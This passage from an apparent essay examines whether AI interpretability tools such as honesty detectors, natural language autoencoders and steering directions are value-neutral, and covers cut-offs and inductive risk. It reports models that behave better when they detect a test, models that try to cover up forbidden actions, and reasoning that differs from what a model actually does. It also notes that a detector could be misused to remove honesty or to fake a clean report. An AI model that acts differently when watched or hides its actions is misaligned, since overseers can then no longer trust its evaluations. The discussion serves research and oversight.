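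In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) go further and turn activations into sentences. They train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

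The descriptions can still be wrong. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used to assess its model Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier tool of this kind could invent content, so the assessors looked for concepts that it mentioned consistently at several points in a text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposes explanations that are easier to check. Feng trains a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction. Anyone with access to the original model can run a passage through it and check whether the passage activates the direction. The passages activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder elements that Feng kept out of training.

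Feng's method could help an outsider find out what the first team meant by "dishonest". If many of the passages for the team's direction were polite compliments, the outsider would learn that the team had counted white lies as dishonest, even if it had never published its examples.

This training rewards accurate reconstruction without reference to a moral standard or to how the results will be used, so people have to supply a standard when they read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions revealed facts about a user that the model could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. An auditor might use such a description to find out why a hiring assistant ranks women lower, but an employer with the same access could use it to learn things that candidates had chosen not to say.

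### What laboratories look for

Anthropic says its interpretability team aims to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. The team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now gives more attention to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

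One reason to read a model's internals is that developers can learn less from what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey says this decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. Another reason is that investigators want to know what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

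Laboratories also use the tools to check whether their tests work. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report published with the model, has sections on measuring the internal signs of this awareness and on suppressing them to see how behaviour changes. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that when researchers subtracted an "eval-awareness" direction from this model's activations, its score for misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. The 8% figure is probably closer to the model's behaviour outside a test, though subtracting a direction can also disturb other things in a model.

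Anthropic tried several interpretability methods as practical tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their own method in the same assessment. They found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test although its text did not mention one, and they confirmed these cases by independent methods. They also had AI agents try to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The agents did better with the method than without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

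Unlike in that experiment, nobody knows the right answer in a real assessment, so readers have to judge how much the results prove. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts on a later model are more confident than its methods justify. One reason is that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family, so they may have agreed because they shared assumptions. The same worry might apply to natural language autoencoders, since both halves begin as copies of the model under study.

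Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues say the team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that matter for whether advanced AI goes well. This is close to how the instrumental view describes the work, since the team starts with an outcome it wants and picks its tools accordingly. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but questions how the team measures progress. The team uses substitute tasks, and the review asks how researchers would notice if a task no longer had much to do with the outcome they cared about.

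Someone also has to choose which concepts to look for. Deception and awareness of testing matter a lot to a developer who wants to keep a model under control, and they matter to the public too. A user might care more about whether the model adjusts its medical advice to the accent it detects in their writing. If a laboratory built detectors only for its own concerns, they could all be accurate and still serve some people better than others. The laboratory would be responsible for that gap, and it could use the same methods to build the missing detectors.

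### A document that states values and a tool that checks for them

Laboratories also write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how they want their models to behave. In a May 2026 experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained models to understand their specification and found that this affected how the models generalised from later training. *Alignment*, the web page of the Anthropic team responsible for such work, lists training a model towards an ideal character separately from testing whether it stays honest and harmless.

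A model specification and a tool's report can both fail to match the model, but they call for different corrections. In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when his list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. A model specification is like the shopper's list, so when a model lies despite a specification that requires honesty, the developer should change the model. A tool's report is like the detective's list. If it describes a lying model as honest, the report is wrong, and retraining the model would not correct that error.

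This comparison supports the instrumental view. The values are in the document, and the tool only measures how well the model meets them. A company could replace its specification with a worse one and keep using the same tool.

But the tool can check a model against the document only if the tool's labels and the document use words in the same sense. In the layered picture of design described earlier, the specification states a value and perhaps some norms, and the labelled examples turn these into something a program can measure. If the specification says that the model must not tell white lies, the second team has built a faulty detector and should correct its labels. If it says only that the model should be honest, nobody can use the document to show that either team is wrong. The labels then add to the company's stated values, and a contractor with a two-page guide may have written them.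 A company could reduce the problem by publishing its labelled examples with the specification, so that readers could see how it interpreted its own words.

A model can also meet the specification while the product built on it does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that mechanistic interpretability explains a model in isolation, but people deal with whole systems that may include search tools, extra software and other models. Several honest models that pass summaries to one another might still mislead a customer if each leaves out a different caveat.

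### Turning a direction round

Researchers can use a direction to change a model as well as to measure it. In the example, adding (2, 0) to the activations of a typical dishonest answer, (0, 1), gives (2, 1), the average for honest answers. Subtracting (2, 0) from a typical honest answer does the reverse. Researchers call this steering. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measure and alter a set of internal representations that a model can put into words, to study reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's output.

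A company that wanted a more honest assistant could add the honesty direction, and a fraudster with access to the model's weights could subtract it. Similarly, suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests raised its score for misalignment, but a developer who wanted a clean report might strengthen that awareness instead.

Subtracting a list of numbers is just as easy as adding it, whereas the sea dike served one of its two uses much better than the other. This makes the method stronger evidence for neutrality than the bank's attribution program, which people could also use for opposite purposes. Adding and subtracting may not have equally large effects on a model, but that depends on the model and not on the method.

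The name of a direction is also a poor guide to what it does, so a developer can't assume that steering a model towards a pleasant-sounding one is safe. *White-Box Interpretability* describes directions for emotions, which Anthropic's researchers found by contrasting activations on stories about characters who felt different emotions. Steering Claude Mythos Preview towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones made it take fewer.

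Some philosophers who think that artefacts can embody values would still defend that view here. On Kroes and van de Poel's account, a monitor embodies honesty if a laboratory designs it for honesty and it promotes honesty in proper use, even if a thief could reverse it. But the method for finding directions has no such purpose until somebody chooses the examples, so it seems right to call the method neutral and assess each finished detector separately.

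### How sure a developer has to be

Even a good detector makes mistakes, so a developer has to decide how strong a warning should be before anyone acts on it. Many scientists have hoped to keep moral values out of decisions about evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute this value-free ideal to the sociologist Max Weber. Under this ideal, scientists may let values influence which questions they study, but should minimise that influence when they assess evidence and accept theories.

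The main difficulty for the ideal here is inductive risk, which came up earlier when a bank had to decide how many times to run SHAP. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* traces the argument to C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner in the mid-twentieth century. Evidence never makes a general conclusion certain, so the amount scientists need before accepting one depends on how bad a mistake would be. Sterkenburg repeats the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's example of a program that recognises human shapes. People would tolerate more errors if the program switched on an office light than if it helped a self-driving car avoid pedestrians.

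Suppose an internal detector suggests that a new model may deceive its users, and the developer could delay the release to investigate. A needless delay costs 1 and a missed danger costs 9. If the probability of danger is *p*, delaying costs 1 − *p* on average and releasing costs 9*p*. Delay is the cheaper choice when

9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 0.1.

The developer should therefore delay whenever the probability is above 10%. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two companies could read the evidence correctly and agree on an estimate of 30%, yet one might delay while the other releases the model. They may differ about how bad it is to deceive users, or one may have considered only the consequences for itself.

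Anthropic has faced a choice of this kind with the classifiers that block dangerous requests, which aren't explanation tools but also require their operator to balance two kinds of error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set the safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "wider safety margin" because the model had become better at hacking. The company expected this to block some harmless uses, and it offered the same model with looser safeguards to organisations it had vetted. Anthropic could give people different protections, and different amounts of inconvenience, without changing the model.

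Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a similar argument to interpretability. They think researchers' standards of evidence depend heavily on how they want to use their results, and that the field should compare itself with climate science or public health instead of theoretical physics. The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. Someone also has to decide how to measure precision.

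They call explanations value-laden, but they still think an explanation can be right or wrong about the network, so a laboratory can't describe its model however it likes. A faithful explanation has to match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. They also count any goal a researcher has as a value, even curiosity. Choosing how precise an explanation should be becomes a moral choice when the errors a rough one allows would harm other people.

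### Whether the costs belong to the tool

A defender of the instrumental view can say that inductive risk concerns the decision to rely on a tool. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in a similar way in 1956, arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act. A detector that reported a 30% chance of deception would not have to weigh false alarms against missed deception, and each developer could apply its own weighting.

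Sterkenburg's account of the debate gives this reply some support. He takes the claim that an algorithm is value-laden to be about its designers' choices. He cites the philosopher Zina Ward, who thinks it is nearly a tautology that risky choices affect things people care about. To show more than that, one has to show that values gave the designers a reason for their choices. Sterkenburg thinks that some well-known arguments that algorithms are value-laden are too quick, because designers often have good reasons that concern only knowledge. But he concludes that other values inevitably enter when designers put those reasons into practice.

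One place this happens in a detector is the cut-off. Suppose the first team tests its tool on 1,000 honest and 1,000 dishonest answers. Only the first activation affects the score, and in each group its values form a bell curve, centred on 2 for honest answers and 0 for dishonest ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the cut-off halfway, at 1, the tool wrongly flags about 23 honest answers and misses about 23 dishonest ones. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is about 1.27. The tool then flags about 73 honest answers and misses only about 5 dishonest ones. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 9, the total harm falls from about 228 to about 122.

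The halfway point is the best choice here only if both mistakes are equally bad. It would also be best if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm and only one answer in ten was dishonest, because the two differences would cancel out. A programmer who chose it for simplicity would still be choosing a balance between the two mistakes. If the tool displayed only "honest" or "dishonest", everyone who relied on it would adopt that balance, probably without knowing. If it displayed the score and the error rates at several cut-offs, they could choose their own balance. Whether the tool contains a judgment about how bad each mistake is therefore depends partly on what it shows.

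A tool that shows a probability still depends on some earlier choices. Someone who learns from the first team's tool that an answer is 30% likely to be dishonest can apply any threshold they want, but that figure includes white lies. To find out how likely the answer is to be a serious deception, they would have to relabel the examples.
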